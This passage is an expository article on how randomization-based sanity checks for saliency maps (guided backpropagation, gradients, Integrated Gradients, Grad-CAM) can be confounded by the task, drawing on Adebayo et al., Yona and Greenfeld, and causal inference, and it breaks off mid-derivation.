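# How the choice of task confounds sanity checks for saliency maps

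## Saliency maps and the randomization tests

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it mattered to a neural network's decision. People usually view the map as a heatmap over the image. If a network labels a photograph "junco" and the map is bright over the bird and dark over the branches, people naturally infer that the network used the bird. A saliency method computes such a map from a model and an input. Engineers use these methods to debug classifiers and to look for biases a model may have learned in training.

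Saliency methods often disagree, and usually nobody knows what the right map would be. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that doesn't require knowing the right map. They compared a method's map for a trained network with its map for a network with random weights. Guided backpropagation, a method popular for its crisp pictures, gave nearly the same map for both, so they judged it unfit for any purpose that depends on what the model has learned. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) ran the same kind of comparison on images they had assembled for it, and the maps from guided backpropagation clearly changed. They attributed the earlier failure to the task, meaning the images together with the labels a network has to learn, and did not see it as a reason to reject the method.

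### The gradient and guided backpropagation

An image classifier computes one number per class, the class score, and picks the class with the highest. Write $f_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the easy case of a linear model, $f_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score:

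$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

This map is called the vanilla gradient. A large entry means the score is sensitive to small changes in that pixel. Simonyan and colleagues displayed the magnitude of the derivative, taking the largest value across channels for colour images. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still introduces saliency with this method.

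Computing the derivative takes one pass of backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training. It starts at the score and works back to the pixels layer by layer, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule. Between layers, most of these networks apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function $\max(z, 0)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. On the way back, a ReLU passes the derivative through unchanged if its input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise.

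Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced, adds a second condition at every ReLU. Let $z$ be the ReLU's input in the forward pass and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. The signal that continues downward is then

$$R_{\text{vanilla}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\, R \qquad\qquad R_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\,\mathbf{1}[R > 0]\, R$$

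where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Take a unit with forward input 2 and an arriving signal of −0.5. Ordinary backpropagation hands −0.5 on to the earlier layers, and guided backpropagation hands on nothing. The rule discards the paths along which a unit would lower the activation under study, and the pictures come out much cleaner. They are also no longer derivatives of the score, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged.

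### Other ways to improve on the gradient

The vanilla gradient measures sensitivity, which is a different thing from contribution. In a linear model, pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the score, so Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, considered the product

$$E_{\text{grad} \odot \text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. To first order, each entry estimates how much of the score would disappear if the pixel went to zero. The picture itself now enters the map as a factor, and a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the network does with it.

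Gradients have another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated with a network of one input and one ReLU, $f(x) = 1 - \max(1 - x, 0)$. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the vanilla gradient gives no credit to the only input there is. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to the input:

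$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

The baseline represents the absence of anything to see, and for images it is usually a black picture. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of Integrated Gradients add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. If black has the value zero, the factor in front of the integral is the image itself. Integrated Gradients then also multiplies by the input, and it behaves much like gradient times input below.

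Vanilla gradient maps are speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative jumps about between images that no person could tell apart, and they averaged the jumps away:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{E(x + g_1) + E(x + g_2) + \dots + E(x + g_n)}{n}$$

Each $g_i$ is an independent sample of Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $E$ can be any of the methods above. The maps looked best when $\sigma$ was 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and they hardly improved beyond 50 noisy copies.

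Grad-CAM works further up in the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern turns up. They averaged the derivative of the class score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight for that grid, and then added up the weighted grids:

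$$E_{\text{GC}}(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k b_k\, A^k\Big), \qquad b_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{p} \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A^k_p}$$

Here $b_k$ is the weight of grid $k$, and $p$ runs over its cells. The ReLU keeps only the locations that raise the class score. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the networks Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used, so they enlarged it to the size of the image. To recover detail, they multiplied the enlarged map pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map and called the product Guided Grad-CAM. All the fine lines in a Guided Grad-CAM image therefore come from guided backpropagation, which helps explain why the two methods perform similarly in the tests.

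Choosing among these methods was largely a matter of taste. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they compared maps by eye. Sundararajan and colleagues rejected the empirical evaluations they could think of, because a strange map might result from a bad method, a bad model or an unnatural test image. They relied on axioms instead.

### How the tests work

The 2018 proposal is based on randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real experiment with an artificially scrambled one. In a model randomization test, the experimenter computes a saliency map for an image using a trained network, replaces learned weights with random numbers while keeping the architecture, recomputes the map for the same image, and measures how similar the two maps are. If the saliency method depends on what the network has learned, the maps should differ substantially.

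Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights with random ones in several ways. Full randomization replaces all of them at once and leaves an untrained network. Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and moves towards the input, with a new map computed after each step, until no learned weights remain. Single-layer randomization replaces the weights in one layer and keeps the rest, which gives some idea of where in the network a map's content comes from. The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

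The largest network in the study was Inception v3, trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's five best guesses included the correct class for 93.9 percent of test images. Because each of its blocks contains several filters, the cascade went block by block, in 17 steps, and replaced biases and normalization variables along with the filter weights. The study also used two small architectures, a convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and a multi-layer perceptron with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. Adebayo and colleagues trained both on MNIST, which contains small images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothes in the same format. On the digits, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2 percent and the perceptron reached 98.7 percent.

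The label randomization test randomizes the training labels instead of the weights. The experimenter shuffles all the labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains a second network of the same architecture on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained this network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of the properly trained network on the same test images, using only the digits and the clothes. In their hypothetical medical example, a map for a CT scan that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses cannot have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

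A saliency method could respond to one test and not the other, because the two networks differ in what they have learned. An untrained network has learned nothing, whereas the network trained on shuffled labels has fitted its training images very closely. It must have found features that distinguish those images, but these features don't generalize to the true classes.

### How they measured similarity

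Adebayo and colleagues distrusted comparing maps by eye, so they also calculated four similarity scores. Two of these are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks all pixels by their value in each map and then correlates the ranks. In a shorter workshop version of the study, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) explained that they used ranks because a map is useful mainly for ordering the parts of an input by relevance.

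One version of the correlation ranks pixels by absolute value and the other keeps the signs, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose three pixels score 3, −2 and 1 in one map and −3, 2 and −1 in another. The correlation is 1 with absolute values and −1 with signs. If training had no effect on the signs, and they flipped at random between maps while the magnitudes still agreed, the correlation over a large number of pixels would be high with absolute values and near zero with signs.

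The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows at the same place in two images. For windows $p$ and $q$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{pq}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(p, q) = \frac{2\mu_p \mu_q + C_1}{\mu_p^2 + \mu_q^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{pq} + C_2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_q^2 + C_2}$$

with small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ that keep the fractions stable. The left factor is high when the windows are equally bright, the right one when they vary together and to the same degree. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows and, as *DSSIM* (2022) sets out, it reaches 1 only for identical images. (Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, later objected that it favours noisy maps.) The fourth measure splits each map into cells, counts the directions in which brightness changes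 inside every cell, and correlates the counts of the two maps. Its name is histogram of gradients, or HOG, and "gradient" here refers to brightness in the map and has nothing to do with the derivative of a class score. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both suit natural images.

To find out what counts as a low score, they compared maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure Gaussian noise. For the vanilla gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, all four measures were within 0.005 of zero. A score well above zero therefore means that two maps have some real resemblance, but it doesn't show what causes it.

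### Which methods passed

The vanilla gradient passed both tests. Its maps changed as the cascade removed learned weights. They also changed substantially when the labels were random, as did SmoothGrad maps built on the gradient.

Adebayo and colleagues also judged that Grad-CAM passed. Its maps changed when the weights were randomized, and they broke up into more disconnected patches when the labels were shuffled. In the ImageNet cascade, however, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores stayed among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. The judgment therefore depends on the pictures and the other measures, and a reader who had only the SSIM curves would have sorted the methods differently.

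Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the cascade, their maps showed no change on any network or data set, however much of the network was random, and randomizing single layers made almost no difference. In the most striking case, Adebayo and colleagues ran guided backpropagation on a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands, then on the same network with completely random weights, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. The label test was less clear-cut. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still had positive scores over most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels would have found it quite plausible.

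Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Their maps still looked similar after several blocks of the cascading randomization, with the outline of the junco visible. They also stayed similar as measured by SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On that measure, for Inception v3, both methods followed the same curve as the vanilla gradient, which had passed. Whether they fail therefore depends on whether the sign of a score is meaningful, which became a separate dispute.

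The surviving outline comes from multiplying by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by two different random vectors, without using a network, and the structure of the image dominated both products, especially if most of the image was blank. The same thing happens in a linear model, where the vanilla gradient is the weight vector $w$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$. If $w$ is random, the vanilla gradient is white noise, while Integrated Gradients returns a noisy copy of the input. An analyst who looks for a recognizable object in that copy will find one even though the weights are random.

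### The comparison with an edge detector

Guided backpropagation does not multiply by the image, so there must be another reason its maps change so little under randomization. Adebayo and colleagues offered an analogy with edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in brightness without using training data or a model. An edge detector's output still strongly resembled saliency maps for Inception v3. The most similar maps by SSIM came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that reacted least to randomization. When Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in an image except its edges and recomputed the maps, those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much the same as before.

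Because objects have edges, a human viewer can mistake an outline for an explanation. An outline of the bird seems to explain the label "junco" to anyone who already expects the network to use the bird, but an edge detector would produce the same outline even if the network had learned nothing.

They also showed with a small example how edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning. In the example, a network slides a single 3-by-3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and sums the results. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to active ReLUs. In a uniform region of the image, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, the set of active ReLUs changes, and so does the derivative. This does not depend on the values of the weights, so a random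 filter brings out edges as well as a trained one.

It is uncertain how far the miniature case generalizes. It shows that convolution plus ReLU can trace outlines without training, but Adebayo and colleagues suggested only that something similar might hold for deeper networks. The algebra also concerns the vanilla gradient, which passed the tests on real networks, so it cannot fully explain why guided backpropagation failed them.

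### What a failure was supposed to imply

The case for rejecting a method that fails a test rests on its invariances, the changes to the model or the data that leave its map the same. Every method has some, and an invariance is harmful if the task requires detecting that change. Debugging, for example, requires detecting what the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method which fails is "incapable of supporting tasks that require explanations that are faithful to the model", and they held the same for tasks that require faithfulness to the process behind the data. They allowed that a map that ignores the weights may still carry information about the architecture, and they hoped readers would treat the paper as a step towards stricter evaluation, not as a final judgement on existing methods.

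The conclusion that a method ignores the model if its two maps are similar rests on the assumption that a correct method would have returned different maps. The tests do not check this assumption, and Yona and Greenfeld doubted it for pictures that contain a single object.

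## Why a correct map can look the same for a trained and an untrained network

Adebayo and colleagues inferred from similar maps that a saliency method ignores the model. To see what this inference needs, let $M$ be the trained network, $M'$ the untrained one, and $S(x; M)$ the map that the method returns for image $x$. Let $C(x; M)$ be the correct map, which would truly show the parts of $x$ that $M$ uses. Written out in full, the case against a method is:

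1. $S(x; M)$ and $S(x; M')$ are nearly the same.
2. $C(x; M)$ and $C(x; M')$ are clearly different.
3. For every network, a faithful method returns a map close to the correct one.
4. Therefore the method is not faithful, since its map is wrong for at least one of the two networks.

The experiments measured how similar the maps are, and few people would dispute the definition of a faithful method. But the 2018 paper never states Premise 2, that the correct maps for the trained and untrained networks differ, and nobody could check it directly because the correct maps are unknown. If the correct maps are similar, a perfect method returns two similar maps, as an edge detector does, and the test can't distinguish the two methods.

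The missing premise is that changing the weights changes the correct map. This is easy to overlook because it holds for a linear function, the case Adebayo and colleagues used to motivate their test. But a large convolutional network has millions of weights between the pixels and the score, and very different weights can make the score depend on the same patch of the image.

### Digits and single objects

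Yona and Greenfeld used MNIST, whose images each show one digit on a blank background, to illustrate the problem. They argued that an untrained network's map could reasonably highlight the digit if the network forms a good representation of its input. A map that highlights the digit also seems correct for the trained network. The two maps would then agree, and we could not use their agreement to judge the method.

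The example works because the corners are blank in practically every image. Any difference between a network's outputs for two images therefore has to come from the area where people write strokes, whether the network's weights are trained or random.

The argument works less well for details. To tell a 3 from an 8, a trained network has to detect the gaps on the left side of the 3, but there is no reason to expect an untrained network to weight those gaps more than any other part of the figure. The two correct maps may therefore share an outline and still differ in which strokes matter and in which direction. The more closely the two maps match, the less well the argument explains the match. It can explain why both maps show a digit, but it is less convincing for the pair of hand X-rays from the 2018 study, where the guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable. A network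 that has learned to estimate age from a hand presumably relies on some bones more than others.

For ImageNet, Yona and Greenfeld said only that "one could argue" for a similar effect, since the photographs contain a single object that matches the label and sits in the centre. The data partly support this. Annotators gave each photograph in the classification task a single object category, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), a study of how well networks that learn only from image labels can find objects, includes a baseline that gives an estimate of how central the objects are. The baseline used no network and placed a round blob in the middle of every picture. With the best cut-off, the box around the blob matched the annotated box in 52.5 percent of ImageNet images and 59.7 percent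 of images in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Class activation maps, which weight a trained network's last feature maps by the classifier's weights for one class, scored 63.5 and 68.8 percent. A later version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), averaged over three standards of overlap, and the ImageNet gap widened, with 48.9 percent for the blob and 62.4 percent for class activation maps.

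So in about half of these photographs, a map can highlight the object just by highlighting the middle, and two maps can easily agree. But a photograph also has a background, and a trained network may have learned to use the branches behind a junco or to ignore them. Correct maps can therefore differ more here than on a digit, so ImageNet gives weaker support to Yona and Greenfeld's argument.

### What untrained convolutional networks respond to

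Their argument also assumes that a network with random weights responds to objects at all. The most direct evidence comes from Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*. They used a simple localization procedure that earlier researchers had developed for trained networks. For a 224-by-224 image, the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, outputs 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. The procedure adds them up into a single grid,

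$$A = \sum_{n=1}^{2048} S_n ,$$

where $S_n$ is the $n$-th feature map, and marks every cell whose value exceeds the mean of $A$ as part of the object. The box that results counts as correct if its overlap with the annotated box is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together. Cao and Wu ran this on trained networks and on randomly initialized ones, averaging the random results over three draws of the weights.

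| Percentage of objects located | ImageNet, trained | ImageNet, random | CUB-200, trained | CUB-200, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, summed feature maps | 51.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| ViT-Base, summed feature maps | 50.9 | 40.5 | 48.6 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-50, class activation maps | 52.9 | 33.8 | 50.0 | 26.0 |

Training added only about three or four percentage points to ResNet-50's score with summed feature maps. Cao and Wu conjectured that this has to do with texture. Backgrounds tend to be smoother than objects, and a smooth region is more likely to end up with zeros after successive ReLUs. A location with many zeros has a low sum and falls below the mean.

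Cao and Wu tested the conjecture by changing the network. Replacing ReLU with the arctangent lowered the random network's score to 36.6 percent on ImageNet and 18.1 percent on CUB-200. With only one block in each of its four main stages, the network scored 42.1 and 31.8, while a version about twice as deep as the original scored 50.0 and 45.0. Depth and the activation function clearly matter. The conjecture's claim about zeros is less secure, because softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that never outputs an exact zero, scored 51.0 and 51.6, higher than ReLU. They concluded that an activation function helps if it suppresses negative inputs and lets positive ones grow without limit.

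The effect also varies with the architecture. A box around the entire picture succeeds in 38.8 percent of ImageNet images. A random AlexNet, an older and shallower network, did worse, at 34.6 percent, and random VGG networks did barely better, at 40.0 to 41.4 percent. A random ViT-Base, the only transformer tested this way, fell about ten points short of the trained one on ImageNet and almost seventeen on CUB-200. But a random Inception v3 reached 52.2 percent on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3 for their ImageNet tests, so the premise that the correct maps differ is in doubt for the network where it mattered most.

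Still, these figures support Yona and Greenfeld less than the first row of the table suggests. A saliency map explains a class score, but the summed feature maps are not specific to any class. Class activation maps are, and with random weights their score fell from 52.9 to 33.8 percent on ImageNet, below the score for boxing the whole picture. In an untrained network, the class score combines the feature maps using random positive and negative weights, which can cancel out the response to the object. The object might still raise or lower the class score, but Cao and Wu did not measure that.

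Centring is another difficulty. The blob in the middle of the picture scored 52.5 percent on ImageNet, more than the random ResNet-50, and on CUB-200 it beat the trained one as well. The comparison is rough because the blob was scored at the best cut-off, but it means an ImageNet score near 50 percent can't establish that a network has found the object. Cao and Wu also showed heatmaps for photographs with several objects, and the random network's heatmaps highlighted more than one of them. This is better evidence against a preference for the centre, though readers have to judge it by eye.

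### Studies that control for position and size

Neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain have run more tightly controlled experiments. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested untrained AlexNets on grayscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of other objects, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded more strongly to faces than to the rest. At their significance threshold of 0.001, chance would produce about 43 at most. The preference held for new faces that weren't used to select the units, and rearranging the parts of a face weakened the response, so the units weren't just detecting eyes or patches of skin. Other units were selective for other objects. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*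 reports a similar experiment with nine object categories, which also found selective units in an untrained AlexNet.

The objects matched in size and position, so centring cannot explain these results. But the face units make up about 0.6 percent of the layer. Their existence shows that an untrained network contains information about objects, but not how much a random class score depends on that information.

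*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tested saliency maps more directly, using a cascading randomization of ResNet-34 on ImageNet. It scored the maps with deletion metrics, which measure how the prediction changes when the pixels a map ranks highest are removed. Maps from the fully randomized network still scored slightly better than pure noise, so the architecture contributed a little.

Several studies reported that untrained networks match brain activity in the visual cortex as well as trained networks do, or better. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traces one such result, for the first visual area of the cortex, to a convention for normalizing the data. With a readout fixed in advance, the trained network did better on two sets of brain scans. The untrained network's apparent advantage had come largely from how strongly it responded to each image overall. Cao and Wu's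 summed feature maps also measure the overall strength of the response at each location, so a good score does not imply that the trained and the random network respond to the same features there.

Cao and Wu's evidence is also coarser than a saliency map. Each cell in their grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a box around a few cells only roughly describes what a network uses. The evidence makes it plausible that the correct maps for both networks cover much the same region, but it cannot explain why the two maps would agree line by line.

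### How edges appear without training

Finer agreement can also arise without training, at least in the one-filter network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed. With $w$ for the 3-by-3 filter and $\sigma$ for the ReLU, the output of that network is

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \sigma\big((w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w * x)_{ij} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} w_{km}\, x_{i-k,\,j-m}$$

Away from the border, the pixel $x_{ij}$ enters nine of these terms. It enters the one at position $(i+k, j+m)$ with weight $w_{km}$. Let $a$ be 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. The chain rule then gives

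$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

Pixel brightness affects the map only by changing which ReLUs are active, so the map is flat in uniform regions and can change near an edge. For example, suppose a single row of pixels has a dark stretch of brightness 1 followed by a bright stretch of brightness 5, and continues unchanged on both sides. We can compare two unrelated filters of three weights each on this row, (−1, 3, −1) and (−2, 1, 2).

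| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient, filter (−1, 3, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, filter (−2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Both maps are flat except around the edge. The values there differ, and at pixel 3 even the signs do, but someone looking at the maps as pictures would see a line in the same place. The gradient measures each network's sensitivity exactly, so if the correct map is the one that shows sensitivity, both maps are correct even though they look alike.

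Random weights usually have mixed signs, and strong edges in the image will then often show in the map. But if a filter's weights and the pixels are all positive, every ReLU stays active and the map is flat. A faint edge may also fail to switch any ReLU on or off, and so not show in the map.

### Architecture as a prior

Adebayo and colleagues also discussed how an architecture acts as a prior, a set of assumptions about images built in before training. They noted that untrained networks can provide useful features for classification, and cited work in which a randomly initialized network, fitted only to one damaged picture, removed noise or filled in missing parts. They wrote that random networks "correspond to non-trivial representations".

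Like Adebayo and colleagues, Yona and Greenfeld cited work by Andrew Saxe and colleagues on random weights and by Dmitry Ulyanov and colleagues on image restoration, but they drew a different lesson. They took a good untrained representation as a reason to expect the correct map of an untrained network to show the object. Adebayo and colleagues had instead concluded that a map that ignores the weights should be used only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

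*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) showed that a VGG network with random weights could synthesize realistic textures. It also pointed out that if an untrained network yields the same visualization as a trained one, the visualization helps people understand the architecture rather than the training. This limits what people can learn from the visualization, but it may still be accurate.

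### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Yona and Greenfeld criticized only model randomization. Their argument seems to apply to the label randomization test too, but this is an inference that they did not test.

Adebayo and colleagues took the idea for this test from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which showed that standard networks can fit completely random labels without changing the training settings. A network that has memorized shuffled MNIST labels has to distinguish thousands of images that differ only in the digit drawn on them. Its correct map should therefore lie on the digit, as it does for a network trained on the true labels.

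A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image a network's prediction depends on, whether or not the prediction is right. A wrong answer about an image of a zero can still depend on the shape of the zero. The usual reading of the test overlooks this. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), for example, describes the maps for such an image and treats it as a problem that many methods gave sensible-looking explanations for a network that could only guess.

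Networks trained on random labels also learn some of the real structure in images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved for convolutional and fully connected networks that such training aligns the principal components of the weights with those of the data. In their experiments, networks pretrained on random labels learned new tasks faster than networks trained from scratch, even after a correction for the size of the weights. They also found that specialization in the later layers can hide this benefit.

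Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, used findings of this kind to criticize randomization tests in general. He argued that if a network extracts real knowledge from corrupted labels, researchers may blame the explanation for a similarity that comes from the model. This is a fair worry about shuffled labels, but it doesn't carry over directly to random weights. An untrained network has extracted no knowledge, so the argument in that case has to rest on the architecture.

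The label test may still be the stricter of the two for details within the digit. A properly trained network should respond to what all 3s have in common, while a network that has memorized an arbitrary label for every 3 has to respond to what makes each one unusual, such as a slant or a thick stroke. Correct maps for the two networks should therefore differ within the digit, even if both stay on it. The guided backpropagation maps in the 2018 study roughly fit this pattern, since they changed visibly and still covered most of the digit. But a method that mostly redraws its input, as guided backpropagation may do, could give the same result.

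### Whether an untrained network has anything to explain

A critic might accept all of this and still argue that the resemblance is a defect, because a random network has learned nothing. On this view, the network contains nothing to explain, so a method that draws a sensible map for it has gone wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) raises a general form of this worry. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics indicated brain activity related to the photographs. The paper uses the name for any case where an analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, and its examples include saliency maps.

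An untrained convolutional network responds to the pictures it is shown, unlike the salmon, whose apparent brain response to photographs came from running many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The network's class scores change when the picture changes, and in Cao and Wu's experiments the localization accuracy of a random ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points across draws of the weights. For any function, trained or not, there is a correct answer to which pixels a score depends on.

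In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) considered the same reply for language models. They studied sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into features that people may be able to interpret. In many settings, features from random transformers scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as features from trained ones. The scores dropped to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's word representations with random noise, so the method was picking up some structure in the random networks. They acknowledged that a random network performs a basic computation, such as preserving patterns already present in the text, and that the autoencoders might describe it faithfully. But features became less tied to single words in later layers only in the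 trained models, a difference the standard scores had missed.

The objection is still partly right. People usually consult a saliency map to find out what a network has learned, and they can't learn that from a map that would have looked the same before training, even if the map is perfectly accurate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends using random networks as a baseline that a finding about a trained network has to exceed before anyone credits it to training. An engineer who wants to know whether training taught a classifier to look at the bird should therefore disregard a map that an untrained classifier would also have produced. But before discarding the method, the engineer would need to try it on images where the two networks ought to rely on different things.

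## The causal argument about tasks, models and maps

Yona and Greenfeld backed their digits example with a more formal argument. They treated the model randomization test as a causal question about how much a map changes because the network changed. In their analysis, the task is a confounder, a common cause that distorts the apparent effect of the network on the map, and a fair test has to average over several tasks to remove the distortion. Their averaging formula holds up, but their diagnosis of confounding does not, which affects what their experiments can refute.

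### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct causes as arrows, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. In the textbook chapter *The Effects of Interventions*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) begin with an example in which hot weather raises both ice cream sales and crime. The graph has one arrow from temperature to sales and another from temperature to crime. Sales and crime rise and fall together, although neither causes the other.

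If we observe low ice cream sales, we can expect less crime, because low sales suggest a cold day. If someone forces sales down by closing every ice cream shop, crime stays the same. The notation $do(X = x)$ means that someone sets $X$ to the value $x$, as in the second case. This deletes every arrow into $X$ in the graph, because the usual causes of $X$ no longer determine its value.

Confounding can also hide a real effect. In another of their examples, 78 percent of the patients who took a drug recovered, against 83 percent of those who didn't. But men recovered more often with the drug (93 against 87 percent), and so did women (73 against 69 percent). The pooled figures mislead because about three quarters of the women took the drug and only a quarter of the men, and women recovered less often either way. The remedy is to compute the recovery rate for each sex separately and weight it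 by that sex's share of all patients:

$$P(Y = y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y = y \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z)$$

Here $X$ is the drug, $Y$ is recovery and $Z$ is sex. If everyone took the drug, 83.2 percent would recover, and if nobody did, 78.2 percent would, so the drug helps.

Sex distorts the pooled comparison through the path drug ← sex → recovery. This is a back-door path, meaning one that begins with an arrow into the treatment. Such a path can make treatment and outcome vary together even if neither affects the other. Holding a variable on the path constant blocks the path, unless the arrows on both sides point into that variable, in which case holding it constant can open the path. A set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion if it blocks every back-door path and includes nothing that the treatment affects. The formula above, with that set in place of $Z$, then gives the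 causal effect.

### The graph for the saliency test

Yona and Greenfeld drew a graph with four variables. $T$ is the task, $X$ is the image and $S$ is the saliency map. $M$ is a switch that equals 1 for the network trained on the task and 0 for the untrained network. The task has an arrow to the image, because it determines which images come up for testing, and an arrow to $M$, because the trained network learned from it. The image and $M$ each have an arrow to the map, since the method computes the map from an image and a network. The path they identified as confounding is

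$$M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S.$$

They wanted the effect of the network on the map for one particular image $x$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \mathbf{E}[S \mid X = x, do(M = 1)] - \mathbf{E}[S \mid X = x, do(M = 0)]$$

The expectation $\mathbf{E}$ averages over any randomness in the saliency method. To get rid of the $do$, they conditioned on the task, which blocks the path. Each of the two terms then becomes an average over tasks, with $m$ standing for 1 or 0:

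$$\mathbf{E}[S \mid X = x, do(M = m)] = \sum_t \mathbf{E}[S \mid X = x, T = t, M = m]\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

In the drug example, each sex was weighted by its share of all patients. Here the question concerns a single image, which provides information about the task it came from, so each task is weighted by its probability given that image. This follows Pearl and colleagues, who use the probabilities within a subgroup to calculate effects within that subgroup. Setting $M$ by hand doesn't change these weights, because neither the task nor the image depends on $M$.

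If the saliency method involves no randomness, the expectation for $M = 1$ is simply $S(x; M_t)$, the map for the network $M_t$ trained on task $t$. For $M = 0$ it is $S(x; M')$, the map for the untrained network. Subtracting one from the other gives the formula that Yona and Greenfeld call Equation 1:

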